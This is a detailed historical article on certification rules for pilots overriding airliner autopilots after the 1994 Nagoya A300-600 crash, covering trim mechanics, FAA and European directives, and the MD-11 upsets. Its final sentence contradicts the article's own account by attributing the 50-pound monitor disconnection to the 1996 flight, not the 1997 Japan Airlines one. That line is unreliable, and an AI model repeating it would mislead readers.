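# Certification rules on pilots overriding autopilots after the 1994 Nagoya crash

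## Autopilots, trim and certification before 1994

An autopilot moves an airplane's controls so that the airplane follows a path the crew has selected, such as an altitude, a heading or the radio beam that leads down to a runway. A pilot who wants to fly by hand should switch it off first. Sometimes pilots push or pull on the controls while the autopilot is still engaged, which regulators call an override. American and European regulators adopted specific rules on override for airliners only from 2006 onward, mainly in response to the crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. The crash killed 264 people after the pilots had pushed against an engaged autopilot. The earlier regulation covered switching an autopilot off at some length but never mentioned overriding one.

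### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

Two surfaces at the tail control an airliner's pitch, or how far its nose points up or down. The elevator is a hinged panel that moves with the control column in front of each pilot, and pushing the column forward lowers the nose. The elevator is attached to the stabilizer, a larger horizontal surface that a motor can slowly tilt by a few degrees. On the A300-600, the stabilizer has about three times the elevator's area, according to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a case study of the Nagoya accident by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

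An airplane's balance changes as it burns fuel, slows down or lowers its flaps, and each change tends to make the nose rise or fall. A pilot can hold the nose in place with the elevator, but must then keep a steady force on the column. To remove that force, the pilot trims the airplane by moving the stabilizer, usually with switches on the control wheel, to an angle at which the airplane balances by itself with the elevator nearly in line with the stabilizer.

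An autopilot works in the same two stages. It corrects pitch from moment to moment with the elevator, through a servo (a powered actuator connected to the pilots' controls). If it has to hold the elevator off center for some time, a second function, automatic trim, moves the stabilizer to take over the load. This keeps the elevator's travel free for the next gust. The airplane also does not lurch when the autopilot disengages, because the elevator was carrying almost no load.

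Automatic trim depends on the airplane's own imbalance being the only steady load on the elevator, and a pilot's push on the column violates that assumption. If the autopilot is flying a climb and the pilot pushes the column to descend, the elevator moves nose-down and the airplane falls below the path the autopilot is steering for. The autopilot keeps commanding nose-up, and automatic trim moves the stabilizer nose-up to match. The nose starts to rise again, the pilot pushes harder, and the stabilizer keeps moving nose-up.

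The figures in this example are invented for illustration. One degree of stabilizer has the same effect on pitch as two degrees of elevator, the elevator has 15 degrees of nose-down travel, and automatic trim moves the stabilizer nose-up by a quarter of a degree per second. At first the pilot needs 4 degrees of nose-down elevator to fly the path he wants. Each second of trimming adds half a degree to that, so he needs 9 degrees after ten seconds and 14 after twenty. At 22 seconds the elevator reaches its stop. The stabilizer has then moved 5.5 degrees, and any further movement will raise the nose however hard he pushes. If he instead lets go at twenty seconds and the elevator returns to neutral, the 5 degrees of stabilizer movement act all at once, with the effect of 10 degrees of nose-up elevator.

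An airplane in this state is out of trim, meaning it would pitch by itself if the pilot released the force now holding it. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), which proposed the agency's new rule, calls this configuration a jackknife, with the two surfaces aerodynamically opposing each other. The pilot's increasing push hides the problem as it grows. For most of those 22 seconds the airplane goes roughly where he wants, and the main symptom is that the column gets heavier.

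### Three ways to take control

Pilots learn to disconnect the autopilot with a button on the control wheel. The button is easy to press, but the pilot must first know that the autopilot is engaged and realize that it is causing the airplane's unexpected behavior. Disconnecting leaves the stabilizer where the autopilot had trimmed it, so the pilot must hold the column firmly while running the stabilizer back.

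A pilot who feels a heavy column may reach for the trim switch, since that is how pilots relieve the force in manual flight. On some airliners this works, because using the switch also disengages the autopilot. The FAA listed that feature among several in a December 2016 reply, printed in the *G-LGNO Safety Recommendation Document* (2016) from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. On the A300-600, the switches had no effect while the autopilot was in command mode. The crew could still turn the manual trim wheel on the center pedestal, which disconnected the trim system and let them move the stabilizer directly. This is harder than using the switch, because the pilot must first recognize that the stabilizer is the problem and then remember a control seldom needed in a hurry.

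Of the ways to override an autopilot, pushing or pulling on the column takes the least thought. The FAA's 2004 notice gives some reasons pilots do it, such as a failed system, another airplane in the way, or a wish to help the autopilot level off. The effect depends on the airplane's design. On the A300-600, a force of more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) on the control wheel disconnected the autopilot in every mode except landing and go-around, the mode that flies the climb after an abandoned landing. In those two modes, the force moved the elevator but left the autopilot engaged. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) on Nagoya by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the autopilot's trim orders "are not canceled".

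Airbus's operating manual explained this override as protection against abnormal autopilot behavior and cautioned about the out-of-trim risk. Presumably the designers also wanted to keep an accidental nudge from disconnecting the autopilot close to the ground. The same push had two different results, and a pilot had to know the mode to predict which would occur.

Even where force does disconnect the autopilot, the threshold is a compromise. If it is low, a bump on the column can disconnect the autopilot when the pilot is not ready to take over. If it is high, a pilot can push steadily just below it for a long time while the stabilizer moves. The FAA considers forbidding override worse than either problem, because the crew may need to force the controls as a last resort when something has failed or when they must swerve to avoid a collision.

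### Who certifies airliners, and by what documents

Before an airline can fly a new type of airliner, a regulator has to certify that the design meets safety standards. In the United States, that regulator is the FAA. *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), the final version of the FAA's new autopilot rule, cites section 44701 of title 49 of the United States Code as the source of the FAA's power to prescribe minimum standards. The standards for transport category airplanes, which include airliners, are in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is why the autopilot rule is numbered 14 CFR 25.1329. Part 25 also applies to imported airplanes, so Airbus had to satisfy the FAA to sell in the United States.

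In Europe, the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which national regulators developed common standards, published JAR-25. It was based on part 25 and kept the same section numbers, and 37 countries accepted airplanes certified to it. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) came into being on 28 September 2003 to take over the JAA's work, and its standards, CS-25, took effect the following month. JAR 25.1329 and CS 25.1329 are therefore successive European counterparts of the American section 25.1329.

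A new rule in any of these codes does not normally apply to airplanes already flying. Each type has a certification basis, the set of dated rule versions it had to meet. If the manufacturer later changes the design, it may have to meet newer versions, depending on whether the change is significant. The FAA explained in 2004 that adding an automatic landing system to an airplane without one is a significant change and brings in the current rules. Replacing an analog autopilot with a digital one is not significant by itself, so an earlier version of the rule may be enough. An applicant can also avoid the latest version by showing that compliance is impractical, for instance because the cost is out of proportion to the gain in safety. Improved autopilot rules therefore apply mostly to new types, and older types can remain in production and service under earlier versions.

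The documents that regulators issue differ in force:

- A rule, such as section 25.1329, is binding. A design that does not meet the rules in its certification basis does not get its certificate.
- An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply with a rule. It is not mandatory, and a manufacturer may propose another way. The European equivalents have gone by several names, among them "advisory circular joint" and "acceptable means of compliance".
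- An airworthiness directive is a binding order about airplanes already in service. The FAA issues one under part 39 of its regulations after it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other airplanes of the same design.

Manufacturers also send airlines service bulletins, which recommend changes to airplanes they have already delivered. The changes are mandatory only if a regulator issues a directive requiring them. Otherwise the airline can put them off, as China Airlines did in 1993 and 1994 with an Airbus bulletin on the autopilot logic described above.

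### The autopilot rule before 2006

The relevant American rule for the A300-600R and its contemporaries was section 25.1329 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Automatic pilot system* (1978), in the version that took effect on 1 December 1978 and remained in force until 2006. It required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively", so that it could not interfere with their control of the airplane. Both control wheels had to have a quick-release control on the side away from the throttles, so that a pilot could disconnect the autopilot with one hand and keep the other on the throttles. The rule also prohibited the autopilot from causing hazardous loads on the airplane or hazardous deviations from the flight path, in normal operation or after a malfunction, assuming that corrective action began within a reasonable time. The remaining provisions covered matters such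 as interlocks between connected systems and an indication of the autopilot's mode.

Unlike the rules for small airplanes and helicopters, the airliner rule relied on disengagement alone and did not contain the word "overpower". The small-airplane rule, which appears in a later edition as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot system* (2010), lets the designer choose between quick disengagement and an autopilot that one pilot can sufficiently overpower. The current text of the helicopter rule, the eCFR's *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot and also have a means of disengaging it.

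The proviso about corrective action made it hard to apply the prohibition on hazardous deviations to an autopilot that trims against its pilot, even though the prohibition extended to normal operation. The proviso makes sense when the pilot's response stops the autopilot's error. In an override, the pilot responds by pushing on the column, which keeps the stabilizer moving the wrong way. Another paragraph required protection against "adverse interaction" between components, but only where a malfunction caused it, and an autopilot can produce a severe out-of-trim condition while every part works as designed.

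JAR 25.1329 was almost the same as the American rule. According to the FAA, the only appreciable difference was an added paragraph requiring a warning to each pilot whenever the autopilot disengaged, whether automatically or by the pilot's own action. American manufacturers already fitted such a warning to satisfy a more general rule on alerting crews to unsafe conditions, so cockpits differed less than the rules did. The warning guards against a situation in which nobody is flying the airplane. It does not alert a crew pushing against an autopilot that is still engaged.

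The FAA's *Automatic Pilot System Approval* (1968), advisory circular AC 25.1329-1A, described how a manufacturer could show compliance. The FAA issued it on 8 July 1968 and, according to its web entry for the circular, *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1968), cancelled it on 17 July 2006. It centers on malfunction tests. The test team feeds a false signal into the autopilot, equivalent to the worst single failure, including a failure of automatic trim. After recognizing the problem, the pilot must wait three seconds before correcting it in climb, cruise and descent, and one second in turns and on low approaches. The recovery must not overload the structure or lead to a dangerous departure from the flight path. On instrument approaches, the pilot may know the purpose of the flight but not when the failure will come. In practice, "a reasonable time" meant these delays. The FAA justified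 them on the ground that operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the airplane and the autopilot at all times.

The pilot could recover by overpowering the autopilot or by using the quick-disconnect device. Only airplanes with a certification basis earlier than 12 August 1957 and no disconnect button on the wheel needed an autopilot that the pilot could overpower in every tested condition, with a momentary column force of no more than 50 pounds. For a jet airliner with a button on each wheel, overpowering was optional. *Automatic-pilot System*, the JAA's European guidance (on the FAA's website in a copy dated 2022), had much the same provision. It also included a stricter paragraph for the United Kingdom, which required that the pilot be able to overpower the autopilot whether or not the airplane had a button.

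Even the British version would not have caught the problem in the illustration above. It limited the force a pilot needs when taking over from a faulty autopilot. Neither document describes a test in which the pilot pushes on the column for half a minute against a working autopilot and testers then check the stabilizer's position.

The FAA explained the omission in 2004. Designers had assumed that a pilot dissatisfied with the autopilot would always disengage it by hand before touching the controls. Training supported this assumption. According to *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006), a report in the trade paper Aviation International News, crews of advanced airplanes learn that only one pilot, human or automatic, should fly at any given time. Airbus's manual for the A300-600 warned crews not to try to change the airplane's path with the flight controls unless they had first disconnected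 the autopilot. This was sound as a rule for pilots, but crews did not always follow it. In 1985, 1989 and 1991, crews of Airbus A300s and A310s pushed against an engaged autopilot and ended up badly out of trim, though they recovered each time.

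## The A300-600 and A310 directives after Nagoya, 1994–1997

The crew of China Airlines flight 140 got into the same state at Nagoya on 26 April 1994 and did not recover. Over the next three years, the French and American authorities issued orders about the autopilot on the A300-600 and its smaller relative, the A310. The first orders required that a pilot be able to disconnect the autopilot by pushing on the column, but only above 400 feet. By 1997 France had ordered, and the FAA had proposed, that pushing on the column should disconnect it at any height and in any mode.

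### The last 100 seconds of flight 140

The Nagoya flight was approaching at night with 271 people on board and visibility of 20 kilometers. The first officer had switched off both autopilots and was flying by hand while the captain monitored. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) reconstructs the rest of the flight almost second by second.

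At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally moved the go lever, which selects go-around mode. The lever sits below the thrust lever knob and moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers gripping the knob, so it is easy to trip while adjusting thrust. The engines sped up and the airplane leveled off above the glide path, the radio beam it had been following to the runway. The captain noticed the slip and told the first officer to disengage something, most likely the go-around mode. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The Commission could not establish which pilot, but thought the crew may have hoped the autopilots would return the airplane to the beam. Go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots commanded a climb.

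The first officer was already pushing on the column, and the captain told him to push more. The stabilizer began to move nose-up from 5.3 degrees and reached its limit of 12.3 degrees 17 seconds later. Meanwhile, the elevator went from about 3.5 to 8.5 degrees nose-down. For the first ten seconds the push kept the nose from rising, and the airplane began to descend toward the beam. After that the nose rose despite the push. The voice recorder recorded three sounds that the Commission attributed to the pitch trim switch, which had no effect while the autopilots were engaged. The captain pointed out twice more that the airplane was in go-around mode, but to leave that mode completely the crew had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral one. They had probably tried only the landing-mode button, which could not cancel it.

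After 31 seconds, the first officer switched off the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed at its limit. "I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. The trim switches would now have worked, but neither pilot used them for another 22 seconds. At about 570 feet, the wing's angle to the oncoming air was so steep that an automatic function called alpha floor increased thrust to prevent a stall. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so more thrust also pushes the nose up. The captain took over and pushed the column to its forward limit, but the airplane was still climbing. He then chose to go around and added thrust himself. The nose reached 52.6 degrees above the horizon, the speed fell below 75 knots, and the airplane stalled and fell from about 1,700 feet. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the go lever moved, and seven passengers survived.

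The captain may not have known that the autopilots were on. If he did, the Commission thought he may have believed that the first officer could overpower them, perhaps because of his own experience on the Boeing 747. That belief had some basis, because the A300-600 had a "supervisory override" that let pilots help the autopilot by putting pressure on the wheel during capture of the approach beam. But in go-around mode, the same action drove the airplane out of trim.

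### A modification waiting for a repair

After the 1985 incident, Airbus made the autopilot disconnect at 15 kilograms of force, except in landing and go-around modes. Incidents in go-around mode followed at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991. Airbus then issued service bulletin A300-22-6021, dated 24 June 1993, before the Nagoya accident. It extended the force disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. At Nagoya, the stabilizer moved all the way to its limit before the airplane descended through 880 feet. The Commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the out-of-trim condition.

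China Airlines received the bulletin in July 1993. Airbus had marked it "Recommended", the second of four categories, and the airline decided to have its flight control computers modified when they next needed repair. It had sent out four computers for repair in 1991 and eight in 1992, so it could have expected to work through the fleet fairly soon. But no computer failed between the date of the bulletin and the crash.

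The Commission attributed this partly to Airbus and the French authorities. Airbus had taken three to four years to respond to the incidents with modifications, and had not explained their technical background well enough for airlines to judge the urgency. The Commission thought the French authorities should have pressed Airbus sooner and issued an airworthiness directive making the bulletin mandatory. The FAA adds in its case study of the accident that Airbus cited operational benefits or passenger comfort when it classified the bulletin. An engineer reading that would not have learned that the bulletin addressed a risk of losing control of the airplane.

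### The NTSB's letter of 31 August 1994

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, made the first detailed argument for going beyond the Airbus bulletin. The Japanese investigators had shared the recorder data with its staff, and the Board wrote to the head of the FAA almost two years before the official report appeared. The data showed no failure of the engines, flight controls or structure, and the weather had played no part, so the Board looked at the design. It argued that an airliner should have enough redundancy to survive one failure, one omission or one slow reaction by a pilot. It thought the accident would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected as the pilot pushed, or if an alert had told the crew that the stabilizer was moving.

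The Board supported this by comparing Boeing and Douglas airliners. On those airplanes, it wrote, several things could disconnect the autopilot: force on the column, a difference between the elevator positions commanded by the pilot and the autopilot, use of the trim switch, or trimming the stabilizer by hand. Cutout switches could also interrupt the electric trim when the pilot moved the column against the stabilizer's motion. Other protections included warning lights, a horn for stabilizer motion and an autopilot that could not trim nose-up in go-around mode. All of these worked at any height, including in landing and go-around modes. The Board gave them as examples and did not say which models had which, so the comparison does not prove that every Boeing or Douglas airplane would have protected the Nagoya crew. But if the Board was right, other manufacturers had for years allowed force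 on the column to disconnect an autopilot close to the ground.

The NTSB made three recommendations to the FAA:

- A-94-164: require immediate and recurrent training for A300 and A310 crews on the hazard of pushing or pulling against the autopilot in landing or go-around mode.
- A-94-165: review the autopilot logic of both types and require changes as necessary, so that a specified input to the flight controls or trim system disconnects the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode.
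- A-94-166: require an alert that pilots will notice whenever the stabilizer is moving, whatever is commanding it.

The second recommendation went further than Airbus's bulletin, under which the autopilot still did not respond to column force below 400 feet. Airbus argued that pilots would need only slight inputs at that stage, and that the forces should not become very high before landing. The Board replied that the stabilizer would still have time to reach its limit before touchdown. A rough calculation supports the Board. An airliner on a 3-degree glide path at 140 knots descends about 12 feet per second, so it takes some 32 seconds to cover the last 400 feet, and the stabilizer at Nagoya reached its limit in 17 seconds.

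### The orders of 1994

In France, where Airbus built the airplanes, the Direction Générale de l'Aviation Civile (DGAC), the civil aviation authority, had already issued directive 94-185-165(B) on 17 August. It took effect on 27 August, four days before the NTSB's letter. Its second revision, the DGAC's *Autopilot overriding protection* (1996), begins with an instruction to insert a warning in the flight manuals on receipt. The warning told crews that working against an engaged autopilot in pitch could be hazardous. Pilots who had to intervene in an abnormal situation were to disengage the autopilot and check the trim.

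Operators had longer to modify the airplanes. By late August 1996, 24 months after the original effective date, they had to change the flight control computers of their A310s and A300-600s so that force on the column would disconnect the autopilot above 400 feet. The directive doesn't specify the force, but it relies on Airbus's service bulletins, and the one for the A300-600 set it at 15 kilograms. Certain older A300s, including the version in the Helsinki incident, needed a wiring change by the same deadline so that column force would disconnect the autopilot in every phase of flight, with a test every 4,000 flight hours. According to the NTSB, Airbus had considered a specific modification unnecessary on its older models. The DGAC ordered one anyway, and for a time the older design had more complete protection than the A310 and A300-600.

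The FAA followed with directive 94-21-07, issued on 7 October 1994 and effective on 2 November. It covered the computers for which Airbus already had modified software and gave operators 60 days, until 1 January 1995. As in France, pilots would be able to disconnect the autopilot by force in go-around mode only above 400 feet. Airbus had no modification ready for the remaining computers, and the FAA proposed a separate 24-month deadline for them in its *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A310 and A300-600 Series Airplanes* (1994). The agency attributed the difference in deadlines to the urgency of the problem and Airbus's assurance that it had enough parts for the first group. Directive 95-25-09, of December 1995, required modification of certain computers for the same purpose.

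Writing in Flight International in January 1995, David Learmount attributed the FAA's short deadline to an incident at Paris Orly on 24 September 1994, when an A310 pitched up and stalled before its crew regained control at about 1,000 feet. The FAA's documents mention only the Nagoya accident. If Orly did hurry the agency, it was an odd reason for this change, because the crew had already disengaged the autopilot and were flying by hand with automatic thrust, so an autopilot that disconnected under force could not have helped them.

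The FAA estimated that the modification would take about one hour of labor per airplane and cost $60, with Airbus supplying the parts free. But China Airlines had to send its computers to a repair shop in Singapore, which began offering the work in December 1993. By the Commission's reasoning, a modification of about that size would have prevented the accident.

The French and American orders also relied on a warning in the flight manual, but there was good reason to doubt that it would work. Airbus had added a caution about overriding the autopilot to its operating manual in January 1991, more than three years before the Nagoya crew overrode theirs. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found the manual contradictory because it presented the override as a protection but prohibited it when the autopilot was behaving normally. A pilot who did not understand what the airplane was doing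 had no way to tell which applied.

The 1991 manual was also unclear about where the exception for landings began. The NTSB took it to mean that force on the control column could not disconnect the autopilot below 1,500 feet in landing mode. The Commission described the limit as 400 feet, but noted that a reader could not tell whether "LAND mode" began when the crew selected it or later, when "LAND" appeared on their displays.

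### Why 400 feet

The argument for having the autopilot ignore column force near the ground is based on automatic landing. In thick fog, a suitably equipped airplane can fly itself to touchdown while the crew see little or nothing of the runway. At the descent rate above, the last 100 feet take about eight seconds. If a pilot knocks the column then and the autopilot disconnects, a pilot has to take over by hand, without a view of the ground, and either raise the nose for touchdown or climb away. An automatic go-around needs the same protection because the crew may have to abandon the landing very late, in the same fog.

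Learmount attributed this reasoning to Bernard Ziegler, then Airbus's chief engineer, who said he had opposed the result. According to Ziegler, the JAA had insisted on the exception for automatic landing and, by extension, go-around. The FAA had then accepted the airplane on the same terms. Late in 1993, after two A310 incidents, the authorities agreed to limit the exception to heights below 400 feet.

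Some of this account is doubtful. K. M. Perrin, head of the flight department in the safety regulation group of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), replied in a letter to the magazine that the A300-600 and A310 were older than the JAA's common procedures. The French and German authorities had certified them jointly, and the CAA had validated the result. The article also dates the French order for the new software to December 1993, but the directive dates from August 1994. Perrin did not deny that European regulators had wanted protection from accidental disconnection, so the reasoning probably holds even if Ziegler named the wrong body.

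The airplane's trim warning, a sound that Airbus called the "whooler," originally accompanied stabilizer movement in both manual and automatic flight. The CAA complained that it sounded excessively during the flare, the last few seconds of an automatic landing, and asked for less of it. Airbus responded by removing it whenever the autopilot was in command mode. Ziegler told Learmount that the CAA had ordered the suppression, but Perrin denied that it had. The Commission agrees with Perrin, though it relied on a statement from British accident investigators. At Nagoya, the stabilizer moved for 17 seconds without the sound, in a dark cockpit where the trim wheels and position indicators were easy to miss.

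The airplane lacked two features that might have saved it because of problems that arise in the last seconds of an automatic landing. Both omissions applied much more widely, and they affected the Nagoya crew, who had been flying by hand in clear weather, above 800 feet. Omitting the features only in the last 400 feet would have been enough for that flight.

The case for keeping even the smaller exception depends on how often pilots would accidentally disconnect an autopilot with a force of 15 kilograms, and how often they would deliberately push against it below 400 feet. Neither Ziegler nor the NTSB gave figures for either. The NTSB's position is stronger in one respect, because the disconnect warning should tell both pilots at once that somebody must fly, whereas the A300-600 did not warn its crew when the stabilizer moved the wrong way. That problem could stay hidden until the pilot let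 go or added thrust. But the crew at Helsinki did not notice when their autopilot disconnected, and a warning is of limited use to a pilot who cannot see the runway and has a few seconds left.

The Commission described a case that the 400-foot limit did not cover, in which a crew begins a go-around from very low, finds the nose too high, and pushes the control column forward. Below 400 feet, the autopilot stays engaged and trims nose-up against the push. On a modified airplane, the same push would presumably disconnect the autopilot once it climbed past 400 feet, leaving the pilots to deal with whatever trim had built up. Something similar had happened at Moscow, where the autopilot disconnected only after the stabilizer had moved, and the airplane stalled three times.

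The European authorities eventually gave way. FlightGlobal's *Disconnect option* reported that the JAA had changed its philosophy on disconnecting the autopilot of these types during precision approaches because of the lessons of Nagoya. The accident gave no direct evidence about the last 400 feet, since the stabilizer had reached its limit well above that height. But it had shown that two qualified pilots could oppose an autopilot for half a minute without understanding what it was doing, and there was no reason to expect a crew with less height and time to do better.

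### The pilot's priority and the disconnect button

The French accident investigators, the Bureau Enquetes-Accidents (BEA), took a more general approach on 24 January 1995, recommending a study of how to maintain the pilot's priority over automatic flight systems "under all circumstances". The BEA suggested having the systems disconnect when the pilot's actions contradicted them, giving the crew a clear message or alarm about the contradiction, or doing both.

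The BEA based this on seven accidents and incidents between 1989 and 1994, among them Helsinki, Moscow, Nagoya and Orly. In each, the pilot flying acted against an active automatic function, often without realizing it, and the other pilot did not notice either. Not all involved an autopilot or an Airbus. At Tahiti in 1993, a Boeing 747-400's automatic thrust started a go-around during a hand-flown approach. The first officer held the thrust levers back, but one slipped from his hand about two seconds before touchdown, and the airplane ended up in a lagoon. In the 1994 crash of an A310 in Siberia, the captain's son, sitting in a pilot's seat, turned the control wheel and overrode the autopilot in roll. The crew at first misunderstood why the airplane was banking.

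The BEA chose these events because they shared a pattern, so the list doesn't indicate how common the problem was. The events do show that the Airbus directives covered little of the problem, because only those at Helsinki, Moscow and Nagoya involved pilots pushing on the column while an engaged autopilot trimmed against them. The Helsinki incident also supports the BEA's second suggestion, because the autopilot disengaged at some point without the crew noticing.

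The FAA's *Recurrent Training on the Hazard of Attempting to Counter Autopilot Commands* (1995), a bulletin for the inspectors who oversee US airlines, took effect on 15 May 1995. It responded to the NTSB's first recommendation, which had asked for immediate training eight and a half months earlier. Inspectors were to make sure that A300 and A310 crews learned about the hazard and acceptable ways to correct it, including disconnecting the autopilot with the button on the control wheel or through the panel used to select its modes. If the autopilot had not captured a stable approach, the pilot could disconnect it and fly by hand, or go around.

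The bulletin did not list pushing on the column among those methods, although by then the FAA's deadline for the first group of modified computers had passed. The omission was reasonable because a push still did not work below 400 feet, and a pilot under pressure should not have to work out whether the airplane is above that height before deciding how to take control. The bulletin also repeated the NTSB's concern that a pilot could still drive the stabilizer to its limit close to the ground.

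The Nagoya crew's training records give reason for caution about what such training can achieve. The first officer had trained in a simulator in France in late 1992. A demonstration of autopilot misuse during a go-around, which Airbus had added after Moscow, was marked complete on his instructor's check sheet, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not find out what the demonstration had consisted of. The captain had trained in Thailand on a simulator that, according to French and Taiwanese officials and others concerned, did not reproduce the override in go-around mode.

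### Extending the disconnection to the ground, 1995–1997

In an October 1995 proposal, the FAA acknowledged that the manual warning it had ordered the year before did not accurately describe the autopilots of modified airplanes. The warning said that overriding the autopilot in landing or go-around mode did not cancel automatic trim, but after the software change this was no longer true of go-around mode above 400 feet. The FAA therefore wrote one warning for crews of unmodified airplanes, that automatic trim worked against them in both modes, and another for crews of modified airplanes, that it did so in landing mode and, below 400 feet, in go-around mode.

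Directive 96-08-07, effective on 23 May 1996, made these warnings mandatory and gave operators ten days to insert them. For more than 18 months before that, modified American airplanes could have carried a binding warning that described them incorrectly. The new text was accurate, but pilots still had to remember that the same push had different effects depending on the mode and the height.

Airbus removed that distinction with a further modification, 11454, which let column force disconnect the autopilot below 400 feet as well. Aviation Week's *Airbus Provides Third Way To Fly A300-600, A310 Manually Below 400 Feet* quotes an Airbus spokesman describing the change as part of a program of continuous safety improvement. France made the modification mandatory on 31 July 1996 with directive 96-150-203(B), which also required operators to remove the temporary warnings from their flight manuals.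 Japan's Ministry of Transport also endorsed the change, according to Aviation Week's *Deactivation Status*.

The French order came 12 days after the date of the Japanese report, which recommended improving the disconnect and override functions and the protection against an out-of-trim condition. The two were probably less directly connected than the dates suggest, because Airbus's bulletins on testing the new disconnection are dated 16 July 1996, three days before the report. The design work must have been well under way by then.

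The United States was slower. The FAA's proposal of April 1997, again under the same title, would have required the modification within 24 months of the final directive's effective date, so that the crew could disconnect the autopilot by force "regardless of its mode and the altitude of the airplane". The NTSB had asked for this in A-94-165. The proposal does not specify the force. The FAA estimated that the work would take 25 hours and cost $3,078 per airplane, including parts, or $237,006 for the 77 airplanes on the American register. After the modification, operators would remove the warning from the manual, since it would no longer be true.

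None of these orders restored the trim sound while the autopilot was engaged, which was the subject of the NTSB's third recommendation. A pilot who pushed with less force than the threshold could therefore still move the stabilizer without hearing anything. The proposal would require airlines to test the new disconnection before the first flight after the modification, repair any fault before flying again, and repeat the test at least every 18 months. Pilots would hardly ever use the disconnection in normal operation, so without a test a fault could stay hidden until a crew needed it.

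## Upsets on the MD-11 in 1996 and the Falcon 900 in 1999

The orders on the A300-600 and A310 let a pilot disconnect the autopilot by pushing hard on the column, but did not address what happens just after it disconnects, while the pilot is still pushing. On 13 July 1996, 18 days before France extended the force disconnection down to the ground, an American Airlines MD-11 pitched up sharply near Westerly, Rhode Island, when its captain switched off the autopilot while pulling on the column. Similar upsets followed on a Japan Airlines MD-11 in 1997 and a Greek government Falcon 900 in 1999. Eight people died of injuries from these upsets.

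### American Airlines flight 107

Flight 107 was nearing New York from London with 180 people on board, in clear, smooth air. The first officer was using the autopilot to descend from 35,000 to 24,000 feet, with the speed brakes (drag panels on the wings) fully extended. Near 25,000 feet, the captain began to doubt that the airplane would level off in time and told the first officer to slow the descent. The first officer turned the pitch thumbwheel, a control on the autopilot panel that adjusts the rate of descent, but saw no effect.

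Turning the wheel was preventing the level-off. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999), a letter to the head of the FAA, explains that each movement interrupted the autopilot's capture of the selected altitude, and the autopilot waited two seconds after the wheel stopped before trying again. The first officer moved the wheel seven times. McDonnell Douglas had also programmed the autopilot to level off gently, at no more than 0.2 g (a fifth of the force of gravity). At a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute, assumed here for illustration, leveling off at 0.2 g would take nearly 800 feet, and each two-second wait would use another 200. The captain was right that the airplane would not level off at 24,000 feet, but he did not know that his instruction had caused the problem. American's operations and training staff had not known about the delay either, and the manufacturer's manuals did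 not mention it.

The captain took over, retracted the speed brakes and pulled back on the column with the autopilot still engaged. He disconnected it a few seconds later. *Aviation Accident Summary NYC96LA148*, which reproduces the NTSB's accident brief, gives the peak load as 2.28 g, at 354 knots and 23,781 feet. The captain said the pitch-up was like flying through another jet's wake. He pushed forward, and the elevators moved to nose-down, then oscillated back to their earlier position. The airplane leveled off at 23,700 feet, 300 feet below its intended altitude. A passenger in the rear lavatory broke an ankle, and another passenger and two flight attendants had minor injuries.

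The brief, the NTSB's letter and the FAA's 2004 notice all say that the captain disconnected the autopilot himself. A monitor disconnected the autopilot on the Japan Airlines flight, which the NTSB covered in the same letter.

The airplane reacted so sharply partly because of how the MD-11's autopilot moves the elevator, which has four sections. The engaged autopilot was driving one section, and mechanical linkage normally carried its movement to the other three. When the captain pulled, those three moved and the driven section did not follow fully. This took more force than moving the whole elevator with the autopilot off. When he disconnected the autopilot, the driven section moved to match the others, and the resistance to his pull disappeared at the same moment. Both changes raised the nose. McDonnell Douglas staff told the investigators that a pilot who disconnected while pulling would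 find it extremely difficult to avoid moving the elevator further.

### Japan Airlines flight 706 and the elevator monitor

On 8 June 1997, another MD-11 was descending toward Nagoya from Hong Kong on autopilot. The captain believed it was about to exceed its maximum operating speed and pulled on the column to raise the nose and slow down. At about 50 pounds of force, the autopilot disconnected by itself. The airplane then pitched up and down repeatedly, with loads ranging from 2.78 g to minus 0.5 g. Under a negative load, anyone without a seat belt rises toward the ceiling. Thirteen people were hurt, four of them seriously. One of the four, a flight attendant, died of her injuries in February 1999.

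The MD-11 had a safety feature called the Autopilot Elevator Command Response Monitor. The flight control computer calculates and commands an elevator position, and a sensor sends back the actual position. If the two differ, presumably by more than some set tolerance, the computer disconnects the autopilot. This can catch a failure in which the elevator does not move to the commanded position. The monitor also trips when a pilot pulls hard enough to move the elevator away from that position.

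The monitor does not measure force. The 50 pounds on flight 706 was only the pull at which the mismatch reached the limit, so pilots had no fixed figure to learn, unlike on the A300-600, where the figure was 33 pounds. A trip also does not prove that a pilot was pushing or pulling. In court testimony printed in the newsletter of ALPA Japan, a pilots' union, a witness described a monitor trip on the same airplane in March 1998. At 41,000 feet, just after the crew had switched from one autopilot to the other, the autopilot disconnected and the nose rose. Nobody reported an override, and maintenance staff replaced one of the flight control computers. The testimony is second-hand and was given in answer to questions from the defense, but it is consistent with how the monitor works.

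In its 1994 letter on the Nagoya accident, the NTSB listed protections on Boeing and Douglas airliners, including a comparison of elevator positions. In the 1996 MD-11 upset, such a comparison disconnected the autopilot while the captain was pulling with 50 pounds of force.

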